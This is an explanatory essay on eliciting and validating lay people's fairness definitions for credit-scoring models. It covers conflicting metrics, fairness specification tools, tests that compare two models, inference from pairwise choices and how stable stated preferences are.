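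For the CHI study's combinations, Luo and colleagues also suggest plotting the models on a Pareto frontier, a graph of the models that can't improve on one metric without getting worse on another. This would show participants how much of one metric they give up to gain on another, which neither credit study did.

### Combinations that no useful model can satisfy

Some combinations conflict when groups differ in their share of good risks. Among the 300 invented borrowers at the start, 60% of people under 25 had good records, compared with 75% of everyone else. If the model treats the older group as before, perfect scores on these combinations would require the following:

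| Combination | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | Approve 17 of the 40 young bad payers instead of eight |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Approve bad payers as often as good payers |
| Equalized odds and the outcome test | Approve no bad payers at all |

A bank could satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity together, but it would have to approve more than twice as many young bad payers. The conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds follows from the formula for approval rates at the start. The outcome test needs a different calculation. If a model approves a share t of good payers and f of bad payers, and a share b of the group has good records, then the number of good payers it approves for each bad one is:

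(t / f) × (b / (1 − b))

Equalized odds makes t / f the same for both groups, here 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, but b / (1 − b) is 1.5 for the young and 3 for everyone else. Multiplying the two ratios gives the number of good payers the model approves for each bad one, which is 6 among the young and 12 among the rest. Good payers therefore make up 85.7% of approvals among the young and 92.3% among the rest, as the first table shows. These shares can't be equal while both groups have the same t and f, unless f is zero.

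These conflicts arise when every gap must be zero, and thresholds can leave room for a compromise. Suppose the bank raises its approval rate for young people by 5 percentage points among both good and bad payers. It now approves 51 of the 60 good payers and 10 of the 40 bad ones, so it approves 61% of young people, compared with 65% of everyone else. The gaps are 5 points for equal opportunity, 5 for predictive equality and 4 for demographic parity. A participant who accepts gaps of up to 5 points could have all three, though the gap on the outcome test would grow from 6.6 points to 8.7. A researcher should therefore test a combination with the participant's own thresholds before telling her that it's impossible.

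### Languages for writing fairness rules

Computer scientists have built several languages for writing custom fairness rules. *Fairness-Aware Programming* (Albarghouthi and Vinitsky, 2019) presents a Python library that lets developers write a fairness rule directly into a program. The rule resembles an assertion, a line of code stating something that must be true at that point, such as x > 0. A computer can check x > 0 immediately, but a single decision can't show that a bank treats women worse, as *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview of the field, explains. The library therefore counts the relevant decisions while the program runs and reports a violation when the statistics support one with reasonably high confidence. The check covers the people who actually apply, who may differ from those in the test data.

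The user has to be a programmer who already knows which probabilities to compare. The language can express individual fairness and rules combined with AND or OR. Henzinger and colleagues' language covers only group fairness metrics, but it gives more precise estimates for most rules that both can express.

Seldonian algorithms build the rule into model training. The user writes a constraint, such as a maximum gap of 5 points, and chooses how much risk of breaking it to accept. The algorithm trains a model and tests it on data it has set aside. It returns the model only if the test shows with the required confidence that the constraint holds, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. This is useful when combining constraints that may conflict, because the bank doesn't get a model that meets only some of them. But the algorithm can also fail because there is too little data, and the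 user still has to supply the formula.

d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues (2024), in *How Fair Are We?*, describe MODNESS, a tool with its own language for defining a kind of bias and the metrics that would detect it. The tool then writes the code. It isn't limited to people, and one of its examples is whether a recommender system for programmers neglects less popular software libraries. The process involves an expert in the subject, a data scientist and, where necessary, a lawyer. The people whom the decisions affect have no role.

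One of their examples also shows that a dedicated language doesn't prevent a poor translation. The experts want to know whether a university admits people only on their school grades, regardless of gender, and the suggested metric is equalized odds. That metric compares decisions with a record of who deserved admission and doesn't use grades. Conditional statistical parity, with grades as the legitimate feature, or a rule about the model's weights would be closer to what the experts want to know.

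Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, build definitions from blocks called tiles. For example, this expression says that everybody receives the same amount:

all-equal(accumulates(all-agent))

One block lists the people, the next adds up what each person receives, and the last checks whether the totals are equal. Adding a block for what each person needs changes the rule from equal totals to everybody getting at least enough. The software checks that the blocks fit together. A programmer can also prove properties of the code, such as that it matches a formula, but can't prove that the formula expresses what a participant meant.

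Mendez and Kampik acknowledge that writing fairness measures is error-prone, that they have not tested how readable the tiles are, and that they use toy examples. One example, a measure based on the COMPAS dispute, seems to contain an error. Their measures should give 1 for a fair result and 0 for an unfair one, but this one gives the strength of the correlation between group membership and being wrongly rated as high risk. It therefore gives 1 when every member of one group gets a wrong high rating and nobody else does, which is the most unfair result possible.

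All of these tools would help the researcher after a session more than the participant during it. The February prototype is less powerful, but people with no training, sitting with a researcher, used it to produce criteria in about an hour and a half.

### Translation by language models

A language model could take over some of the researcher's work. Current models write far more complicated programs than the seven lines above, so the coding should not be an obstacle. Choosing the right meaning is harder. If a participant asks for "the same chance", a model can write code for demographic parity as easily as for equal opportunity, and both programs will run without errors.

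Neither credit study tested this, and Luo and colleagues say they used no generative AI for the February study's code. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that language models flag too many software requirements as ambiguous, but it doesn't concern fairness or show how often a model would choose the wrong formula.

Researchers could measure that with material they already have. They could give a model only the participant's own words, ask for code and a list of assumptions, and run the code alongside the formula that the participant confirmed. If the two gave different verdicts on several credit models, the translation would be wrong or the words ambiguous. Repeating the request would help distinguish these cases. If the model produces demographic parity six times and equal opportunity four times, the words are probably ambiguous, and researchers should ask the participant which meaning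 they intended. Ten identical answers would be weaker evidence that the words are clear, since the model might make the same mistake every time.

### Data that an organization may not have

Even a correct formula is useless to a bank that lacks the data. What it needs depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Data it needs | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions and each applicant's group | The bank may not record the group |
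| Equal opportunity | Also whether each applicant repaid | Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Counterfactual fairness (simple test) | The ability to rerun the model with a feature changed | Outsiders may have no access to the model |
| Rules about weights | The weights, and how the programmer scaled the features | A supplier may keep them secret |

A bank that makes two-year loans also has to wait up to two years to find out who repaid, and by then it may have replaced the model. The invented participant's criterion avoids this delay because it uses loans that applicants had already repaid when they applied. But it requires a reliable history of those loans, including ones from other banks.

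The law may also limit what a bank can collect. Ramadan and colleagues note that European restrictions on sensitive data don't cover every characteristic that discrimination law protects. Ethnic origin, religion and health count as sensitive, but age and gender don't, so a European bank may find it easier to check a criterion about women than one about an ethnic minority. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes a narrow exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Rules differ between countries and can change, so a lawyer should check the current ones before the bank collects anything.

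A bank could ask applicants to volunteer their ethnicity, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. It could also guess ethnicity from names or addresses, but the metric would then partly measure errors in the guesses. If neither method is good enough, the researcher should tell the participant that the bank can't check her criterion, rather than replace it with one the bank has data for.

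## Checking that the metric measures what the person meant

Code can run without errors on complete data and still calculate something the participant never asked for. Social scientists would say that such a metric lacks construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the idea, or construct, it is supposed to measure. Researchers can't directly observe constructs such as intelligence, social status and fairness, so they infer them from things they can observe, such as test answers or income.

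Jacobs and Wallach apply this thinking to algorithms. They distinguish validity (is the measure right?) from reliability (does it give the same result again?). A New York schoolteacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the measure was unreliable. A measure used in American health care had a problem with validity. Hospitals wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, but their models predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs understated their needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients one model picked.

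*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that the cause of a failure matters, because a measure that isn't valid for one purpose may suit another, while an unreliable measure may rest on a sound idea that needs better execution. So a formula that misses what one participant meant could be what another meant. If the formula is right but the result varies widely because the test data include only 15 women, the researcher needs more data rather than a new definition.

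More recent work applies the same ideas to language models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines models that grade other models' output, and treats poor validity as systematic error and poor reliability as random error. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the human ratings of AI answers that developers use to train models. It argues that researchers should find out whether a rating reflects a real preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's. The same applies to a team that adds up its members' rankings of fairness metrics.

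### Questions for one person's metric

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity and treat each as a matter of degree. They had widely used measures in mind, but their questions also suit a metric that one person defined. Take the invented participant who wanted approval rates for women and men to differ by at most 5 points among people who have repaid a loan:

| Aspect | Question about her metric |
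|---|---|
| Reliability | Would she define fairness the same way next week, and would a new sample of applicants give a similar result? |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible to her? |
| Content validity | Does the formula include everything she said mattered, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with her own verdicts on particular banks? |
| Discriminant validity | Does the result change when only something irrelevant has changed? |
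| Predictive validity | Does it predict anything outside the formula, such as which banks women complain about? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people have good reason to believe, for example that a bank with a proven record of discrimination scores badly? |
| Consequential validity | What would a bank do to meet the criterion, and would she welcome that? |

Asking whether irrelevant changes affect the metric reveals a weakness in comparing approval rates. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns more than a fixed amount, and a smaller share of its female applicants than its male applicants earn that much. If the bank advertises to high-earning women, it will approve a larger share of the women who apply and the gap in approval rates will shrink, even though it would still give every applicant the same answer as before.

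The person's own verdicts are the best available check on the formula, because there is no established measure of what she means by fairness. They are imperfect, though, because she may decide on reflection that a verdict was hasty.

### A test with two models

In read-back, the researcher asks the person to judge a single bank. The researcher can also describe two models that would be ranked differently under different plausible readings of what the person said, and ask which is fairer. The choice shows which kind of inequality bothers the person more.

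As an illustration, take the earlier 200 applicants, with 70 good risks among 100 men and 50 among 100 women. Model A is the one that approved 90% of the good risks of either sex. Model B approves 60 men and 60 women:

| Applicants approved | A: men | A: women | B: men | B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good risks | 63 of 70 | 45 of 50 | 60 of 70 | 50 of 50 |
| Bad risks | 9 of 30 | 5 of 50 | 0 of 30 | 10 of 50 |
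| Total | 72 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The participant sees only these counts. The researcher names no metric and asks, "Is one of these fairer, are they equally fair, or can't you say? Why?" He keeps the following results to himself:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 22 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 | 14.3 points |
| Predictive equality gap | 20 points | 20 points |
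| Outcome test gap | 2.5 points | 16.7 points |
| Wrong decisions | 26 | 20 |

He should also write down beforehand which model the recorded formula favours, so that he can't explain away an unexpected result. If "good risk" means somebody who has repaid a loan, the invented participant's formula passes A and fails B.

Her reason matters as much as her choice:

| Answer | What it rules out | What it suggests |
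|---|---|---|
| "A, because people who'd pay have the same chance." | Demographic parity as her only criterion | Equal opportunity |
| "B, because just as many women get loans." | Equal opportunity as her only criterion | Demographic parity |
| "B, because it makes fewer mistakes." | A concern only with gaps between groups | Overall accuracy |
| "Neither. They both turn down people who'd pay." | Equal rates as enough for fairness | A limit on the share of good risks refused |
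| "I can't say until I know whether it looks at gender." | Any metric based only on these counts | A procedural rule or counterfactual fairness |

If a participant prefers B but gives no reasons, she could want either equal approval rates or fewer mistakes. Asking her to choose between A and model C can show which. Model C also approves 60 men and 60 women, but 5 of those men and 15 of those women are bad risks, so it makes 40 mistakes. She should prefer C if she wants equal approval rates and A if she wants fewer mistakes.

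A bare preference for A over B is just as ambiguous, because A does better on both equal opportunity and the outcome test. Model D approves 63 good-risk and 7 bad-risk men, and 36 good-risk and 4 bad-risk women. Good risks make up 90% of approvals for both sexes, so D is perfect by the outcome test. But it approves 90% of the good-risk men and only 72% of the good-risk women. A participant who prefers A to D is not relying on the outcome test.

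Someone who thinks model A is fairer than model B may consider both fair, or neither. For example, a person who would accept a 15-point gap among good risks may prefer A and still find B acceptable. The researcher should therefore also ask whether it would be acceptable for the bank to use each model.

### Inferring the metric from choices

Some computer scientists would rely on the choices alone. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, propose a method that infers a person's metric from a long series of choices between models. They assume that the person prefers whichever model has the lower cost, and that the cost has a particular form. With two groups and two labels it is:

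cost = (1 − λ)(a₁·FN + a₂·FP) + λ(b₁·gap in FN + b₂·gap in FP)

FN is the share of good risks that the model refuses, FP is the share of bad risks that it approves, and each gap is the absolute difference between the groups. The weights a₁ and a₂ represent how bad each kind of error is, b₁ and b₂ represent how bad each gap is, and λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, represents how much gaps matter compared with errors. The person doesn't need to know any of these numbers.

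A choice between A and B shows how the method narrows down λ, the weight a person puts on gaps relative to errors. A refuses 10% of good risks and approves 17.5% of bad risks. B refuses 8.3% and approves 12.5%, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds. But B has a gap of 14.3 points in FN and A has none, while the gap in FP is 20 points for both. If the person considers both errors equally bad and both gaps equally bad, she will prefer A when 14.3λ is more than 6.7(1 − λ), that is, when λ is above about 0.32. If she picks A, the software can discard every lower value and offer a new pair whose tipping point lies in the middle of the remaining range. This is a binary search, so each answer cuts the range roughly in half.

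The full method has to find the other weights too, so it works in three stages:

1. To find the error weights, it offers models that treat both groups identically. The gaps are zero, so only errors can affect the choice.
2. To find the gap weights, it gives one group a trivial model that approves everybody or refuses everybody. That group's error rates are then 0 and 1, so the software knows which group has the higher rate, and the cost becomes a simple weighted sum of the other group's rates.
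3. To find λ, it gives one group random decisions and varies the error rates of the other.

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of choices the person must make grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights, apart from a factor that depends on the precision required. The proof allows for mistakes, but only when two models score nearly the same on the person's metric. They tested the method on 100 randomly generated metrics for each combination of two to five labels and two to five groups, and recovered weights close to the true ones. In all these tests, a computer simulated the person's choices, always using a metric of the form the method assumes.

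Real people may not choose according to the formula. It compares good risks with good risks and bad risks with bad risks across groups, so it can't express demographic parity when the groups differ in their share of good risks. Suppose a participant picks B because its approval rates are equal across groups. Because B also makes fewer errors, the method would wrongly record that she cares more about errors than about gaps. It would still return precise weights, which wouldn't reveal the mistake.

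The formula also leaves out individual fairness and any rule about features. Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that group metrics have limits and that the assumed form may not match practice. They also leave open whose choices should count. One option they suggest is to run two versions of an internet service and treat the one people use more as preferred. That would be quick, but people may well spend more time on an unfair service.

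The method would also require the person to make several hundred choices at the precision used in the tests, even with only two groups and two labels. Some of those choices would involve odd models, such as one that approves every woman and uses ordinary predictions for men.

### What choices miss and what words miss

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study a more common kind of choice, about one case at a time. For example, a researcher asks which of two patients should get a kidney, then fits a rule to many such answers. Flanigan and Si prove that some values can be entirely absent from the answers.

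Suppose a person is sharing two identical gifts between Ann and Bea and thinks each should get one. If asked who should get the first gift, she can't say, because the answer depends on who gets the second. Suppose she also slightly favours Ann, who is family. Her wish for an equal split favours neither Ann nor Bea for any single gift, so only the slight favouritism affects her answers. Software that treats the questions about each gift as independent would conclude that Ann should get both, and asking more questions of the same kind would not correct the error.

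Other values affect the answers, but misleadingly. A person who thought Ann should get just over half of the gifts in the long run could favor Ann in every answer, and the software would again give Ann everything.

Demographic parity has the same problem. Asking "Should the bank lend to this man or to this woman?" can't reveal whether someone wants equal approval rates, because the right answer depends on the bank's other decisions. The simple test of counterfactual fairness compares the decisions about two otherwise identical applicants, so a question about only one decision can't capture it either. Cheng and colleagues partly avoided this in their child welfare interviews by letting people say that two cases should get the same label.

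The method of Hiranandani and colleagues avoids the problem because participants choose between whole models and can see the overall rates. But they may still be undecided when they have to choose. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews in which people talked through three kidney decisions each. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen people showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth, and eight did so on at least two of the three decisions.

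Flanigan and Si also simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. These people tossed a coin, followed their most important value, or favoured whoever resembled them. The rules the software learned were nearly as good as the ideal on average, losing at most 2.6% of what was at stake, but in the worst cases they lost between 17% and 39%. Letting the simulated people say they were undecided usually helped the software learn faster, and whether they said they were torn or just didn't care made little difference. Flanigan and Si note that real people might overuse this option to avoid thinking. The researcher can reduce that risk by asking what makes the choice hard.

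Words are better than choices between models for establishing what should count at all. A participant can say that the model shouldn't use gender, that late repayment still counts as repayment, or that the bank should treat applicants politely. She can't convey any of this by choosing between models unless someone has already thought to make the models differ on that point.

Choices are better for finding out how much each requirement matters to someone. For example, the February participant wanted equal approval rates and no decision to change with gender. A researcher could offer her one model with equal approval rates that changes 5% of its decisions when gender changes, and another that changes none but has a 10-point gap in approval rates. Many people could pick a model and explain why, even though few could state that trade-off in numbers unprompted. A choice can also contradict a rule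 the person stated and reveal a condition they forgot to mention.

Flanigan and Si propose combining the two. Software would ask people to describe how a rule should behave, use their choices to estimate the weight of each value they mention, and ask for reasons along the way in case new values come up. They have not tested this with people. Because the software could mistranslate the descriptions, they suggest that it keep several translations and ask more questions when the differences between them would affect a decision. The test with models A and B does this by hand for one ambiguous phrase.

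### Asking again later

A metric can match what a participant said in a session but not what she thinks a week later. Participants in the credit studies each took part on only one occasion, so the studies can't show how common this is. But 10 of the 26 CHI participants changed their priorities during the session, which at least suggests that some definitions weren't settled.

The best evidence comes from kidney allocation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated choice varied between 6% and 20%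 of the time on average. Answers varied most when each patient had several things in their favour.

Even 6% is not trivial, and 20% is worse than it sounds. The measure is how often people depart from their own most common answer, so it can't exceed 50%. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 34% over six showings. The people who returned for three sessions were a minority of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, and may have been more careful than the rest.

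These figures also mean that a single changed answer is weak evidence of a changed mind. If a person departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, her answers to the same choice shown twice will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. If she departs from it 6% of the time, they will differ about 11% of the time. A researcher should therefore repeat the choice between A and B more than once, swap the names of the models, and mix in other pairs.

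Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention. These are hard to tell apart. Some of their participants seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, while others varied without a clear pattern. Those who considered fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been bored. We can't tell which from their choices alone, but a person can often explain if someone asks.

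A difference between the record and a later answer may also be the researcher's fault. In a second session, he should ask for the definition afresh before showing the participant the old one, then compare both with the original recording:

| What he finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The recording matches her new answer but not the record | A recording error | Correct the record and recompute the results |
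| The recording matches the record, and she can explain what changed | A changed mind | Write a new version and keep the old one |
| The recording fits both answers | Her words were ambiguous from the start | Ask about a case on which the readings disagree |
| Her answer changes with the wording or order of the question | An effect of the question | Reword the question and ask again |
| Her answer keeps changing and she can't say why | She hasn't decided | Record a range, or record that she is undecided |

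For people who rate AI answers, Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend repeating some questions, rewording them and changing their order. These checks distinguish between people who have no real opinion, people who form one on the spot and people who hold a settled view. In two datasets of ratings, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts when the least consistent raters were left out. Nobody has yet measured whether fairness definitions are similarly unstable, but if they are, a bank's choice of whom to include could determine which metric is chosen.

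A participant can answer consistently even when the researcher has misunderstood her. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a repeat test. A participant who thinks "good risk" means a high earner might choose model A every week for a year, and the researcher would go on recording a rule about repayment unless he asked her what she meant by the term.

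An unstable answer isn't always an error. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a measure can change because the thing it measures has changed, as when adults get shorter with age. A participant whose bank has refused her a loan since the first session may answer differently because she has learned something about lending.

### When a passing score replaces attention

Even a valid and stable metric could do harm if people stop looking for unfairness once a system passes. One dating app user feared that app developers would do this. Jacobs and Wallach similarly warn that once someone labels a system "fair", organizations may adopt it without examining it critically. They also describe how, when American school districts used teacher effectiveness scores to decide who kept their jobs, some teachers taught to the test and some schools manipulated their scores.

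The invented participant's metric could fail her in the same way, because a bank could meet it and still refuse her sister, charge women more interest and ignore their complaints. If the bank then advertised itself as certified fair by its customers, her sister would find it harder to get anyone to listen.

Smith and colleagues similarly conclude from their focus groups that measuring fairness does not ensure fair outcomes. They also note that researchers have paid little attention to whether fairness metrics are valid from the users' point of view. But some of their participants had trouble saying whether a platform treated them fairly, because they didn't know how its algorithm worked. This is a good reason to keep measuring, since a metric can reveal unfairness that nobody can experience directly. A woman whom a bank turns down can't see how many men with the same record it approved, and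 a creator can't see whose posts appeared in place of hers.

In reply, Smith (2025), who led those focus groups, defends "pragmatic fairness" in the dissertation *Measuring the Immeasurable*. This means aiming for an evaluation that is imperfect but good enough, and improving it step by step. Smith accepts that no metric can capture fairness completely, and that a model classed as fair may still be part of an unfair system. But companies have limited time, data and money, and their algorithms make decisions in the meantime. The dissertation draws on five studies with more than 100 people, including users, fairness experts and staff at Kiva and the music service Spotify.

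This is a convincing case for using imperfect metrics, but it is less reassuring about who decides what is good enough. A company that sets the budget, picks the metric and judges the result has a strong incentive to accept the metric early. People who helped define the metric could have the right to reopen it, as Gibin and colleagues suggest for definitions of fairness in general.

An organization can also test whether its metric still matches what people experience as unfair. A bank, for example, could ask refused applicants what seemed unfair, sort their answers by whether the metric covers them, and track both groups over time. If the gap in approval rates shrinks while complaints about approvals continue, the formula or the data may be wrong. If the complaints are mostly about interest rates, the bank needs another criterion. An absence of complaints would be harder to interpret, since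 people may have given up complaining.

The wording of the result also affects whether people keep asking questions. They may stop if they read "This model is fair." A statement such as "Among applicants who have repaid a loan, the bank approves women and men at rates within 5 points of each other" is just as easy to check, and it leaves the sister free to ask why the bank refused her.
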